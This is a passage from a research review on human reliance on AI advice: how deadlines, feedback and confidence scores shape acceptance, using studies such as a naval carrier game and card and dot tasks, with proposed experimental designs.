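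Much of this pattern fits the order in which people saw the advice and gave their answers. Reliance rose in the two arrangements where people saw the advice and the problem together. The pathologists had made estimates two weeks earlier, but they had probably forgotten most of their figures and felt little commitment to them. The results are less consistent where people had answered moments before seeing the advice.

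Task difficulty matters because it affects how much time pressure can worsen a person's own answers. On the alien puzzles, hurried people working alone did much worse, which made the AI more useful. Judging hotel reviews is hard at any speed. People in earlier tests were right about 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing, and the AI in the experiment was right half of the time. A deadline therefore could not make people's own answers much worse, and copying the AI would not have made them more accurate.

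Under time pressure, whether it is better to see the advice first or answer first may also depend on the difficulty of the task. Swaroop and colleagues found that, among people who received a random mixture of arrangements, those who tended to over-rely scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. On easy puzzles, the order made little difference to their scores, and seeing the advice first was quicker. This was an exploratory analysis of part of the sample, so the exact figures are uncertain.

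People under time pressure can sometimes do better by relying more on a decision aid. Shajari and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rieger and Manzey in which time pressure tended to reduce accuracy, and people using an aid did worse than the aid would have done alone. In another study they cite, by Tatasciore and Loft, making an aid more transparent improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

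The timers also differed in what happened when people ran late. None of the timers for the puzzles, tissue images or hotel reviews forced an answer. Running late on a puzzle used up time for other aliens, on an image it meant working from a blurred picture, and on a review it forfeited the bonus. On average, people took only 41 of their 60 seconds on the puzzles and 20 of their 30 on the reviews, so both timers seem to have made people work faster even when they had time left. Rosbach and colleagues based their countdown for the tissue images on the fastest person in a pilot study, so it probably left most pathologists with little time to spare.

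Rewards affect how much a person loses by hurrying. On the alien puzzles, people who worked faster treated more aliens. In the hotel experiment, the number of reviews was fixed, and each correct answer paid 50 cents. But raising accuracy from 50% to 55% by reading carefully would earn someone only 2.5 cents more per review on average, while missing the deadline would lose them any chance of the 50 cents. The pathologists were volunteers and got no bonus for speed or accuracy.

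Higher stakes can slow people down without improving their decisions. When Haduong and Smith threatened to deduct $0.80 for a wrong answer, participants took 40% longer over their first answers and 10% longer to consider the advice. Their accuracy hardly changed, as extra time is of little use to people who don't know how fake reviews differ from real ones. In two of the three groups, they also resisted wrong advice less often than under the ordinary payment scheme.

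No experiment has separated all these influences. To test whether the order of advice explains the disagreement, for example, researchers would have to use the same task and reward for both orders and limit the time for each phase separately. Swaroop and colleagues compared both orders but did not vary the two time limits independently. Cao and colleagues did vary the limits, but only for people who answered before seeing the advice.

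### What it would take to see a threshold move

None of the experiments described here varied both the confidence an AI displayed and the deadline. Haduong and Smith, Rosbach and colleagues, and Swaroop and colleagues changed the time available but gave people no confidence score for each recommendation. The naval game has scores but a fixed 30-second window, and the Clemson trial has neither scores nor a varying time limit. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) compared decisions made in 15 seconds with decisions made in four seconds, but it varied only one thing about the AI, whether people had its help.

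van Rossum (2025) came closer, in a student thesis with 74 participants who judged patterns resembling QR codes. The advice was right either 60% or 80% of the time, came from an AI or a human, and reached people with or without time pressure. This design can show whether a deadline makes people less sensitive to the quality of an adviser. It cannot locate a threshold, because two levels of overall accuracy are too few to show where rejection turns into acceptance.

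Researchers need a range of scores because different changes can produce the same rise in overall acceptance. The table gives an invented example of one person who sees the same number of recommendations at each of five scores.

| Displayed confidence | Long window | Short window, lower threshold | Short window, score ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% accepted | 20% accepted | 63% accepted |
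| 60% | 20% | 40% | 63% |
| 70% | 40% | 70% | 63% |
| 80% | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 63% |
| Average | 46% | 63% | 63% |

In the third column, the revealed threshold has fallen from between 70% and 80% to between 60% and 70%. In the last column, the person has stopped using the score, so there is no threshold. An experiment that recorded only overall acceptance would show the same 17-point rise in both cases.

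With 20 decisions at each score in each window, a person would make 200 decisions, as many as the students who chose between uncrewed vehicles did. The acceptance rate at a single score would still have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, but a curve fitted through all five scores would estimate the threshold more precisely. The long window should come first, ideally on a different day, so that people do not carry hurried habits into it. A comparison group could use the long window on both days to show how much of any change comes from practice.

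Participants would also have to state a threshold before they began. Naming a number might influence their later choices, so researchers could ask only half of them and check whether the other half behaved differently.

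## Repeated games: how reliance changes with experience

People who use the same adviser many times can learn how often its advice is right at a given confidence score, and adjust the score they require before relying on it. They learn this most easily when they see immediately whether each piece of advice was right. In the naval game, the result comes minutes later and has several possible causes, so players can draw the wrong conclusion from it.

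### How the naval game works

In the naval game, players answer questions about the confidence they need and then make choices against a deadline, so their words can be compared with their behaviour. Each player commands a carrier and five aircraft against a similar enemy fleet. An adviser called DefenseAI recommends how many aircraft to send to protect the player's carrier, and another, OffenseAI, recommends how many to send against the enemy's. The player decides once a minute for up to seven minutes, each time within the 30-second window. The software then flies the aircraft and picks their targets.

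The player's aircraft last at most two minutes after launch and cannot fly again. Enemy aircraft start out weaker but stay until destroyed. A player who launches everything at once therefore has nothing left for later attacks. The final score depends on the damage to each carrier, and the screen shows any negative score as zero.

Players could do better by overruling the advisers at the right moments. DefenseAI tended to send several aircraft as soon as enemies arrived, but players who sent defenders later and a few at a time scored higher. Each adviser also observed only its own part of the sea, so the player had to weigh one request against the other.

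Parakh and Feigh recruited 30 people who played video games and analysed data from 26. Half of the 26 saw a confidence score beside each recommendation, and the rest saw only the recommendations. After two practice games, everyone played six test games and was paid between $15 and $25, depending on their results. A player who completed every decision would have seen 84 recommendations.

Of the six games, two were easy, two were medium and two were hard. The advisers were fully trained in the medium and hard games but poorly trained in the easy ones. Players tended to do well in the easy games, where the advice was worse, and badly in the hard games, where it was better, so the final score was a bad guide to the quality of the advice. Players who judged the advisers by their results could easily learn to trust them at the wrong times.

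### What players changed after a bad game

Parakh and Feigh classified each person's strategy in each game. Their scale ranged from players who put most of their aircraft into attack to players who kept most for defence. In between, they placed players who split their aircraft more evenly, ordered by how early and how suddenly they launched their defenders. They then checked whether people changed strategy between games.

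After a bad game, defined as a displayed score of zero, players who had concentrated on attack made more changes than those who had concentrated on defence. So did players who had divided their aircraft but launched their defenders early and together, as DefenseAI usually recommended. After a good game, the difference between attack-focused and defence-focused players was significantly smaller.

The size of these differences is hard to interpret. Parakh and Feigh fitted their model to counts of changes and do not mention adjusting for how often players used each strategy. Without that adjustment, a popular strategy would show more changes because more players could abandon it. The 26 players also supplied only 130 pairs of consecutive games, and pairs from the same player are not independent.

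Large losses made players more cautious. Those who had lost by at least four points moved further towards defence in the next game than those who had won by at least four (p = 0.043). With a cut-off of one point, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.135).

The order of the games complicates this comparison, because players always got an easier game after a hard one and a harder game after an easy one. They may therefore have changed strategy because they saw fewer or more enemies, regardless of what happened in the last game. But fewer enemies should have encouraged attack, so this probably doesn't explain why players became more cautious after heavy losses.

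Players also changed the timing of their attacks. Among those who kept the same overall strategy, many who had attacked early switched to attacking late after a bad game, but they tended to keep attacking early after a good one. Yet the score depended much more on when players defended than on when they attacked. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions. They suggest that players took a loss to mean they had defended too little, so they held their attackers in reserve but didn't reconsider when to launch their defenders.

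OffenseAI usually recommended attacking early, so some of these players may have turned against the adviser whose mistakes mattered less. This is a guess, because the paper does not report how often players accepted each adviser's recommendations. The standard for judging whether players learned the right lesson is also uncertain. Parakh and Feigh identified the best strategy from the scores in these particular games and judged players' corrections against a sequence of recommendations from games the AI played without a human. A player who departed from that sequence faced a different battle and received different advice.

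### The questions players answered

After each game, the 13 players who saw scores said what level of model confidence was "sufficient for you to rely on the DefenseAI's output", and they answered the same question about OffenseAI. They had the same options as in the general question that everyone answered before playing: at least 50%, at least 70%, at least 90%, 100%, or always evaluating the decision. Over six games, this gave up to 12 answers per player and up to 156 in all.

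Several other questions bear on reliance:

- Before the test games, players rated their confidence in playing without help, and said whether they preferred balanced risks or higher ones.
- After each game, players who saw scores said whether either adviser had made a completely incorrect suggestion with high confidence. They could also answer that they had not paid attention to the confidence levels.
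- An open question asked whether following a suggestion exactly might have made them do worse, and what they would do differently next time.
- At the end, players said whether their lack of control over individual aircraft had affected their reliance on the advisers. They also rated how mentally demanding the decisions were.
- They also said whether 30 seconds was too short, reasonable on average, or more than enough.

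A player who chose the answer about ignoring confidence levels after most games had no useful threshold, even if they also ticked "at least 70%". The question about the 30 seconds would help separate players who felt rushed from those who did not.

Parakh and Feigh collected these answers but did not analyse them in their 2026 paper, so it does not compare the confidence players said they needed with the confidence at which they accepted advice. No later paper seems to make this comparison.

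In their earlier design paper, Parakh and colleagues planned to measure a related quantity, the reliance calibration value. This is the number of high-confidence suggestions a player accepts plus the number of low-confidence suggestions the player rejects, divided by the total number of suggestions. A value of 1 would mean that the player always followed the confidence score. To calculate the value, researchers must choose the lowest score that counts as high confidence. If they chose 70%, a player who consistently required 90% would get a lower value for every rejected suggestion scored between 70% and 90%, even if those suggestions were bad. The value therefore measures how closely a player's choices match the researchers' threshold and doesn't show how consistently players apply their own.

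### What the score meant

In the question after each game, players read that the score showed how sure the AI was that its suggestion would lead to the best long-term outcome. But the score came from the probability that the AI's policy, or decision rule, gave to the chosen action.

The score is the probability the policy gives to an action, which can differ a great deal from the action's chance of success. If a carrier is about to sink, the policy might give 95% to sending every remaining aircraft because everything else is worse, and the player might still lose. In a safer position, sending two aircraft might work as well as sending three, so the policy could split its probability evenly between them and show a score of 50% for good advice. A player who treats the score as a chance of success will be too hopeful in the first case and too doubtful in the second.

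The two papers also describe the calculation differently. Parakh and colleagues say the scores were softmax probabilities. Softmax is a formula that turns a network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, which can be shown directly as percentages. Parakh and Feigh describe the score as a log probability, which is never above zero. The natural logarithm of 0.7, for example, is about −0.36. The software may have converted the log probability back into a percentage, so the two descriptions could refer to the same number.

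It is also unclear whether the probability covered only the number of aircraft or their targets too. According to the design paper, each adviser chose the number of aircraft and a target for each one, but players saw only the number. Suppose a policy gives 80% to sending three aircraft and, independently, 80% to each of their three targets. The probability of the number alone is 80%, but the probability of the whole action is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A player who asked for 70% confidence would accept the advice under the first calculation and reject it under the second.

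Parakh and colleagues warn that overruling an adviser could also make its later scores a less reliable guide to performance. The advisers trained without humans, so a player who ignored their recommendations could create situations they had never encountered in training. Players who overrule the advisers most often might therefore see the least reliable scores, even though they have the most reason to look for one they can trust.

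### Learning what a score is worth

People can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence scores when they get immediate feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how the scores related to the AI's accuracy.

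The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores differed between groups. The overconfident adviser's scores were too high, the underconfident adviser's were too low, and in the last group low scores went with right answers. The last column of the table shows how well someone would have done by judging the AI right whenever its displayed score was at least 70%.

| Adviser's scores | Best cut-off | Right judgements, trials 1–10 | Right judgements, trials 41–50 | Expected result of a fixed 70% cut-off |
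|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 62% | 86% | 89% |
| Overconfident | 75% | 55% | 87% | 94% |
| Underconfident | 25% | 62% | 88% | 55% |
| Reversed | 50%, accepting below it | 42% | 69% | 11% |

A fixed requirement of 70% confidence would have worked well with the overconfident adviser but been nearly useless with the underconfident one, so people who started with one would have had good reason to drop it.

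Li and Steyvers described the learning with a model in which a person converts the displayed confidence c into a perceived accuracy v:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust, the tendency to think the AI is right whatever its score, and w is sensitivity to the score. After each trial, the person compares v with the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts b and w in proportion to the error. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI is right and it turns out to be wrong, the error is −0.8. At the learning rate estimated for the overconfident adviser's mistakes, b then falls by about 0.37, which alone lowers an 80% judgement to about 73%.

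The model also gives a rough revealed threshold, the score c at which the person thinks the AI is as likely to be right as wrong. This is where log(c/(1 − c)) equals −b/w. With the average starting values, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, the threshold is about 30%. By the end of the session, which typically took nine minutes, it had risen to about 66% for the overconfident adviser but was still about 29% for the underconfident one, close to the best cut-off.

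A starting threshold of 30% is far below what most clinicians would probably require, but the participants faced a much easier decision. They had no useful evidence of their own and earned one cent for a correct judgement, whether they judged the AI right or wrong, so they only had to decide which was more likely.

People found the reversed scores much harder. In that group, 44% were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. In the model, these people's average sensitivity to the score was close to zero, which suggests that they had mostly stopped using it. They seem to have stopped treating a high score as a good sign but not to have learned that it was a bad one.

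Learning was unusually easy in this experiment because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. An ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Even the standard scores were not calibrated in the usual sense, since advice scored 70% was nearly always right. If an adviser were right on 80% of the cases it scored at 70%, and on 85% of the cases it scored at 90%, an operator would need many more examples to notice that the scores were inaccurate.

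### Learning when to trust one's own judgement

An operator usually has their own opinion as well as the adviser's score, and has to learn how to combine the two. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) studied this with a card game in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*. They recruited 703 people, used data from 302 of them to adjust one of the advisers, and divided the other 401 among four groups.

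In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and stated their confidence that it was red. The player then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could revise the guess. Players gained a point for a correct final guess and lost a point for a wrong one, and each point was worth £0.12 at the end.

The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, but the players' own confidence was more useful in some groups than in others. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez varied this by choosing which cards players saw. Suppose the AI gives a 60% chance of red for two piles, one actually 70% red and the other 50%. In the poorly aligned group, players tended to see too many black cards from the redder pile and too many red cards from the blacker one, so for the same AI score they would feel more confident about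 red when red was less likely. In a better-aligned group, players saw cards biased the other way, which exaggerated the real difference between the piles. Another group saw an unbiased sample.

Alignment here means that red is at least as likely when the person and the AI are both more confident about it as when they are both less confident. An adviser can be calibrated without being aligned with the person who uses it. In the example, the score of 60% is right on average across the two piles, but a player who combines it with their own impression in the natural way will make worse decisions.

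When their first guess was not the best one, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the poorly aligned group. When their first guess was already the best, they kept it one or two points less often. Adjusting the scores for the poorly aligned group, using data from the 302 extra players, raised both rates by about two points, although the evidence for the increase in switching to the best guess was weak.

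Some of the 15-point difference may come from players in the poorly aligned group having fewer chances to correct themselves, rather than from their judgement. The biased samples in that group made the cards look more like the AI's score, so when players were wrong at first, the AI was more often wrong too, and no disagreement prompted them to change. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found fewer disagreements in that group.

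The instructions may also have made players too willing to follow the AI. Players were told that the AI saw every card in the pile, though its confidence might not be fully accurate. But its score carried only about as much information as 13 cards, fewer than the 21 that players saw themselves.

This experiment did not test whether players improved over the 24 rounds. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) worked out how much alignment could help players learn. If the person and the AI are perfectly aligned, the best rule is a threshold on the AI's score that depends on the person's own confidence. A player who leans towards red should need a lower score to choose red than one who leans towards black.

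Alignment gives players much less to learn. The researchers sorted players' confidence into four levels, and the AI had 12 possible scores. Without alignment, a player might have to learn the best choice for each of the 48 combinations, twice as many as there were rounds. Alignment reduces this to four thresholds, one for each confidence level, and every round at a given level helps the player locate its threshold.

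The mathematical result bounds regret, the payoff a learner loses compared with someone who knows the best rule from the start. With H levels of human confidence, B possible AI scores and T decisions, worst-case regret without alignment grows at least in proportion to √(HBT). With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps it to at most the order of √(HT log T), which doesn't depend on the number of AI scores. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran learning algorithms on data from the card game, those that looked for thresholds had lower regret in all four groups, even though alignment was never perfect. People may learn more slowly than these algorithms, or differently.

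### When the result comes late

The card game made the result of each round easy to see. After each round, a screen showed the drawn card, the player's first and final guesses, and the points won or lost (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez include the screen in their preprint). Players then said whether they had won points by changing their guess because of the AI, lost points by doing so, or not changed their guess.

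Even this feedback could mislead. If a pile is 70% red, a player who correctly changes from black to red will still lose 30% of the time. When that happens, the accurate answer would be that they lost points because they followed the AI, although following it was the right decision. Players need several rounds to tell bad advice from bad luck, and asking this question after every round may encourage them to judge the adviser on one card.

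Luck is only part of what makes it hard to learn from experience in the naval game. A player learns the final score after as many as seven decisions, each involving two advisers, and earlier choices determine which aircraft remain for later ones. Players get some feedback by watching the battle develop, but a player who sends three aircraft never finds out what would have happened with two.

| | Dots | Cards | Naval battle |
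|---|---|---|---|
| When the player learns the result | After each judgement | After each guess | Mostly at the end of a game |
| Decisions behind each final result | One | One | Up to seven, with two advisers |
| Whether the player can tell what the other choice would have brought | Yes | Yes | No |

The theory in Corvelo Benz and colleagues assumes that people see the outcome whatever they decide, as in the card game, where a player who guesses red learns what black would have paid. But a lender who refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so a lender who wrongly distrusts high scores could keep refusing good applicants without ever seeing evidence of the mistake. More experience would not necessarily correct that lender's threshold.

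Without feedback, people may not learn which advisers to rely on. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser, and could then change their answers. Some had an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

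Feedback protected people less on a question about which they felt unsure. In the first of the four experiments, 123 students had four conversations with an assistant and then a fifth on such a question. Among those with the unhelpful assistant, the share it persuaded when it disagreed with them fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth, but was 61% in the fifth, even though the assistant's record had become worse by then. The students' average confidence in their own answers, however, had fallen from about 91% on the first four questions to 21% on the last.

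After the final conversation, students with the unhelpful assistant rated how often it had been wrong at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7, and their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5. Most of them had just followed its advice. Their ratings may differ from their behaviour because they gave the ratings after learning the right answer to the last question, and so were describing what they had learned from the mistake rather than what they believed when they made it.

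Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on real advice is often late or ambiguous. Someone who takes career advice from a chatbot and fails to get a job may not know whether the advice was bad, the interview went badly, or another applicant was better. Their experiment did not test late feedback, so it can't show whether such a person would do better than people who received no feedback.

People can also learn how to do the task from an adviser while they are learning how much to trust it. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, by Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues, reports two experiments, with 20 participants each, in which people divided limited resources among cities during an epidemic. In the first, players paired with an AI that reported ten points more confidence gradually became more confident themselves, although they performed no better. In the second, players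 gradually adopted the more effective strategy of one AI, but did not change their approach when they played with another AI designed to imitate people. They reported more trust in the AI that imitated people (a median of 75%, versus 65%), although teams did better with the other one.

The game automatically followed whichever team member reported more confidence, so it did not test reliance. But the results suggest that a person's own skill and self-confidence can change during play. Both affect how much confidence the person should require from an adviser, even if the adviser stays the same.

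### Why a stated threshold can go out of date

Suppose a naval commander says before playing that 70% confidence is enough. In the first three games, they see several suggestions scored at 75% go badly, and from then on they accept only advice scored at 90% or more. Their later choices would differ from their original answer by 20 points, but they may have acted as they intended throughout and changed their mind about how much confidence they needed.

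Asking after the last game can create the opposite problem. If the commander then says "90%" and a researcher compares this with choices from all six games, the commander will look less demanding than they claim to be, because they accepted advice scored at 75% in the early games. Combining early and late choices can also make a sharp threshold look gradual, because the commander found advice scored at 80% acceptable in the first three games but not in the last three.

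Parakh and Feigh questioned players after every game, which makes it possible to follow these changes. An answer given after the third game, for example, can be compared with choices in that game, which may have shaped it, and with choices in the fourth, which it might predict. The second comparison is difficult because players always answered about "DefenseAI", but the adviser with that name was poorly trained in the easy games and fully trained in the others. A player who asks for 90% after an easy game may have chosen a figure that suits the adviser they just used but not the one in the next game.

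Misplaced blame would make the answers even harder to interpret. A player might lose because they launched their defenders too early, but blame OffenseAI and raise their stated threshold for it from 70% to 90%. If they then reject OffenseAI's suggestions scored at 80%, their behaviour matches their stated threshold, but both result from a mistake about why they lost.

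## How short decision windows distort the measurement of reliance

Even players whose thresholds never change can seem to contradict themselves, because a stated threshold usually concerns accepting advice without checking it, while a log of choices records only whether each decision matched the advice. A player who reports always evaluating the decision could match every recommendation without contradicting that answer. A short decision window makes the log even harder to interpret, because some answers come too late and others come before the person has read the advice.

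### How coincidence widens the gap

Suppose a player says they need 90% confidence to accept advice unchecked, and then receives 12 recommendations at each of five scores.

| Confidence score | Decisions that matched the advice | Acceptance rate (a) | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6 of 12 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 65% | 8 of 12 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 11 of 12 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
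| 95% | 12 of 12 | 1 | 1 |

The acceptance rate reaches half at 55%, so the player seems to act on advice 35 points below their stated threshold. But suppose they would have given the same answer as the adviser half the time without seeing its advice. Call this match rate g, and let r be the share of decisions in which the player follows the advice. In the rest, they use their own answer, which still matches the advice with probability g. The acceptance rate is therefore a = r + (1 − r)g, which gives

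r = (a − g)/(1 − g)

The last column of the table shows the corrected rate for g = 0.5. The player would have produced the six matches at 55% alone, so the corrected rate there is zero. The corrected rate reaches half at 75%, which shrinks the gap from 35 points to 15.

A person and an AI are most likely to agree by coincidence when there are few possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, a person who is right 67% of the time and an AI that is right 73% of the time will agree in about 58% of cases if their mistakes are unrelated. Someone who ignored the AI could therefore appear to accept most of its advice at every score.

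The correction assumes that the match rate, g, is the same at every score, but it probably rises with the score if high scores go with easy problems. If g rose in equal steps from 0.4 at 55% to 0.8 at 95%, the threshold would be about 79%. The formula also assumes that a player's decision to follow the advice is unrelated to whether they would have agreed with it anyway. This assumption fails for a player who turns to the adviser only when stuck. They probably match good advice more than half the time on the problems they solve alone, so the formula would overstate how often they followed the advice.

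Even the corrected rate includes advice that the player followed after checking it. The player followed the advice in six decisions at 75% and in ten at 85%. If they checked three of those six and two of those ten, the point at which they accepted advice without checking it half the time is about 81%, and the gap falls to 9 points.

With so few choices, chance can also change the estimated threshold a lot. If the player had accepted one more recommendation scored 65%, the corrected rate at that score would have reached half, and the threshold would have dropped by ten points. Fitting a straight line to all five corrected rates gives a steadier estimate of about 74%, with a standard error of roughly 5 points if the match rate comes from 60 decisions made without advice. The true gap could then plausibly be from about 7 to 25 points.

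A deadline can change the match rate too. Suppose the hurried player would match the advice only 30% of the time unaided. Nine acceptances out of 12 would then mean that they followed the advice in 64% of decisions instead of 50%. The log would show nine acceptances with or without the deadline, so the rise in reliance would go unnoticed.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases its definition of reliance on the assumptions that people can make their own prediction and that they consult the AI's recommendation before deciding. Both assumptions can fail when the decision window is short. A commander who immediately copies the AI's number may never form a view of the battle, and one who spends 29 seconds studying the radar may never read the advice.

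### Answers that come too late or too early

When a person misses a deadline, the software takes a default action, which the log may count as the person's choice. Suppose a commander misses the deadline on three of 12 recommendations at one score and accepts five of the other nine. If the game sends no aircraft after a time-out and the log counts this as a rejection, the acceptance rate is 42%. If the game carries out the recommendation and the log counts this as an acceptance, the rate is 67%. Leaving out the missed decisions gives 56%. Parakh and Feigh recorded how long players took over each decision in the naval game, but they do not report how many times players missed the 30-second deadline or what the game did in those cases.

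A person may also run out of time while trying to get advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which, in some rounds, participants can see an AI's recommendation if they enter a code before a time limit, or they can carry on without trying. Researchers can therefore separate people who did not want the advice from those who wanted it but were too slow. In an ordinary log, the two groups would look the same because both decided without the advice.

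Other people answer on time but without looking at anything. Teoh and Hutcherson (2022), in *The Games We Play*, measured this in two studies of how people divide money. To see each amount on offer, participants had to click on a box in the first study and hover over it in the second. People chose before opening either box in 1.5% of decisions with a three-second limit in the first study, and in 16.5% with a 1.5-second limit in the second. The switch from clicking to hovering may explain some of the difference, but when people had ten seconds and could not answer immediately, the figure was below 0.2% in both studies.

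People missed the 1.5-second deadline in only 5.6% of decisions, about a third as often as they chose blind. Few time-outs therefore do not show that people had time to read the advice. Researchers can check whether people read it by asking about its content. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to select the features the AI had highlighted before they could make a final decision. But this check takes time, and it makes people read advice they might otherwise have skipped.

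### Leaving out slow people

Researchers sometimes exclude people who miss a deadline, reasoning that they did not experience the intended time pressure. Studies of cooperation, which did not involve AI, show that this can be misleading. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated a well-known experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Each participant received a small sum, such as $4, and decided how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split among four people. One group had to decide within ten seconds, and the other had to wait at least ten seconds before deciding.

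In a study by Bouwmeester and colleagues, 65.9% of people in the hurried group missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too soon. When the researchers included everyone, the hurried group gave 0.37 percentage points less of their money than the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they included only people who had kept to the time limits, the hurried group gave 10.37 points more.

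The exclusions removed many slow people from the hurried group but hardly any from the other group. Earlier studies had found that slower people tend to give less, so the hurried group could look more generous even if the deadline did not change how much anyone gave.

The same thing could happen with AI advice. Suppose half of a group copies readily and accepts 80% of advice scored 70%, while the other half checks carefully and accepts 40%. With plenty of time, everyone answers and average acceptance is 60%. Under a deadline, all the copiers but only a quarter of the checkers answer in time. Acceptance among those who answer is 72%, so time pressure appears to have raised it by 12 points, although neither group became more willing to accept advice.

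Comparing each person with themselves does not fully solve the problem, because the decisions a person doesn't finish in time are likely to be the ones they were checking or found hard. Dropping those decisions leaves a larger share of quick acceptances.

Bouwmeester and colleagues acknowledge that including everyone has a drawback too, since it can understate the effect of time pressure if many people ignore the deadline. *Is intuition really cooperative?* describes a sharp disagreement among researchers about which approach is better. Rand, who led the original experiment, called the results ambiguous in *Reflections on the Time Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report* because they fit both a real effect and a selection effect.

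Keeping late answers is more informative than discarding them. In one experiment in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, 41% of the hurried participants missed a five-second limit, but half of those who missed it answered within 6.4 seconds and 87.5% within ten. A strict cut-off would discard an answer given in 5.5 seconds, even though the person clearly hurried.

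Researchers can also calculate how the missing people would have had to behave to overturn a result. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, the hurried group was 127 people smaller than the other, and its members cooperated less. The missing people would have had to give about 60% of their money, on average, to make that result statistically insignificant. For missed decisions about AI advice, researchers can do a simple version of this check by counting them all as rejections and then all as acceptances. In the example with three time-outs, the true rate must lie between 42% and 67%.

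Excluding very fast people can distort results in the opposite direction. Swaroop and colleagues removed participants who spent less than three seconds on at least three of the alien puzzles, as well as those who took unusually long on one. The speed rule is a sensible way to remove people who click at random, but it could also remove people who copy the AI without checking. This can't have mattered much in their larger experiment, where the two rules together removed only 12 people.

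### What happens when people answer first

In an answer-first procedure, researchers can see how often a person's own answer matches the advice, so they don't have to estimate it. If people never change an answer that matches the advice, the corrected rate from the formula equals the switch rate.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, show how much the agreement and switch rates can differ. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly. About half the participants answered before seeing the AI's predictions, and the rest saw them immediately. Participants had no deadline.

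Final decisions matched the AI's prediction 73% of the time, but people who answered first and disagreed with the AI switched only 35% of the time. If the agreement rate was similar in both groups, first answers already matched the AI's in about 59% of cases. That is close to the 58% expected by chance, given that people's first answers were right 67% of the time and the AI was right 73% of the time.

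Spillner and colleagues found that answering before seeing the AI's prediction raised the odds of agreeing with a wrong one by about 58% (p = 0.001). They suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. The finding contradicts earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which answering first reduced over-reliance. It also rests on only four wrong predictions, and participants received a flat £3, so they lost no money by being wrong. It is still a good reason not to assume that people who answer first will rely on advice in the same way as operators who see it at once.

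A deadline makes the procedure harder to use. Suppose a commander has 30 seconds and spends 20 of them on a first answer, leaving ten to consider the advice. Cao and colleagues found that people usually followed advice less when this final phase was short. Giving the commander another 30 seconds after the advice appears would avoid that problem, but would also give them a full minute with the decision. Neither version reproduces a 30-second decision in which the advice is visible from the start.

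Even a brief question about an AI's advice may affect what people do next. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) showed 192 people images labelled by a simulated AI. Some participants had to agree or disagree with the AI, while others only acknowledged its advice. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to delegate the decision to AI in future. Those who had agreed or disagreed were consistently more willing to delegate. The experiment set minimum waits of between 5 and 35 seconds before participants could move on, so it did not test a deadline.

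Humr and Canan counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate. They based this cut-off on earlier research on trust, so it is not a threshold that their participants stated or revealed. Ratings of future willingness also don't show whether people would follow a particular recommendation.

### A design that could measure the gap

An experiment could avoid most of these problems by measuring unchecked acceptance directly. Before playing, participants would state the lowest score at which they would accept the adviser's recommendation without checking it. They would answer separately for a 30-second window and a two-minute one, since a sensible threshold may be lower when there is less time. They could still answer "I would always check", which would count as a threshold that no score meets. Participants would answer again after playing, and a comparison group would answer only then,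 in case asking beforehand changes behaviour.

For each problem, the software would draw a confidence score at random and then give correct advice with that probability, so that the scores are calibrated. Hard and easy problems would be equally likely to get high scores. Everyone would start with the two-minute window, so that habits formed in the shorter window couldn't affect their decisions in the longer one. On another day, a randomly chosen half would switch to a 30-second window, while the rest would repeat the two-minute window to measure the effect of practice.

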